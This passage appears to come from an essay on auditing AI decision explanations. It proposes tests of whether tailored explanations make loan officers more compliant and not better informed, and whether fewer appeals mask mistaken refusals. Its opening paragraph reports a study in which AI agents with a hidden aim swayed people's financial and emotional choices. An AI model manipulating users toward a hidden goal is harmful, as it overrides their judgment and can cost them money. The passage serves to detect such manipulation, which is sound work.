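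Banning a list of persuasive tricks would probably not prevent this. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents with a hidden aim swayed people's choices, and an agent with only the aim could be as effective as one that also used established psychological tactics.

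A better test is to measure how often people accept wrong decisions. An auditor could show a standard explanation to some loan officers and a tailored one to others, using past cases in which the right decision is known. Suppose tailoring raises acceptance of right recommendations from 80% to 90%. If acceptance of wrong ones stays at 40%, tailoring has helped the officers judge the recommendations. If it also rises, from 40% to 50%, tailoring has mainly made the officers more compliant. Asking them how much they trust the system would not distinguish these two outcomes.

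Applicants can't overrule the bank, so the test for them would be whether they still appeal mistaken refusals. If a new explanation letter halves the number of appeals, the bank may say that applicants now understand its decisions. An auditor should check whether appeals against mistaken refusals have also halved.
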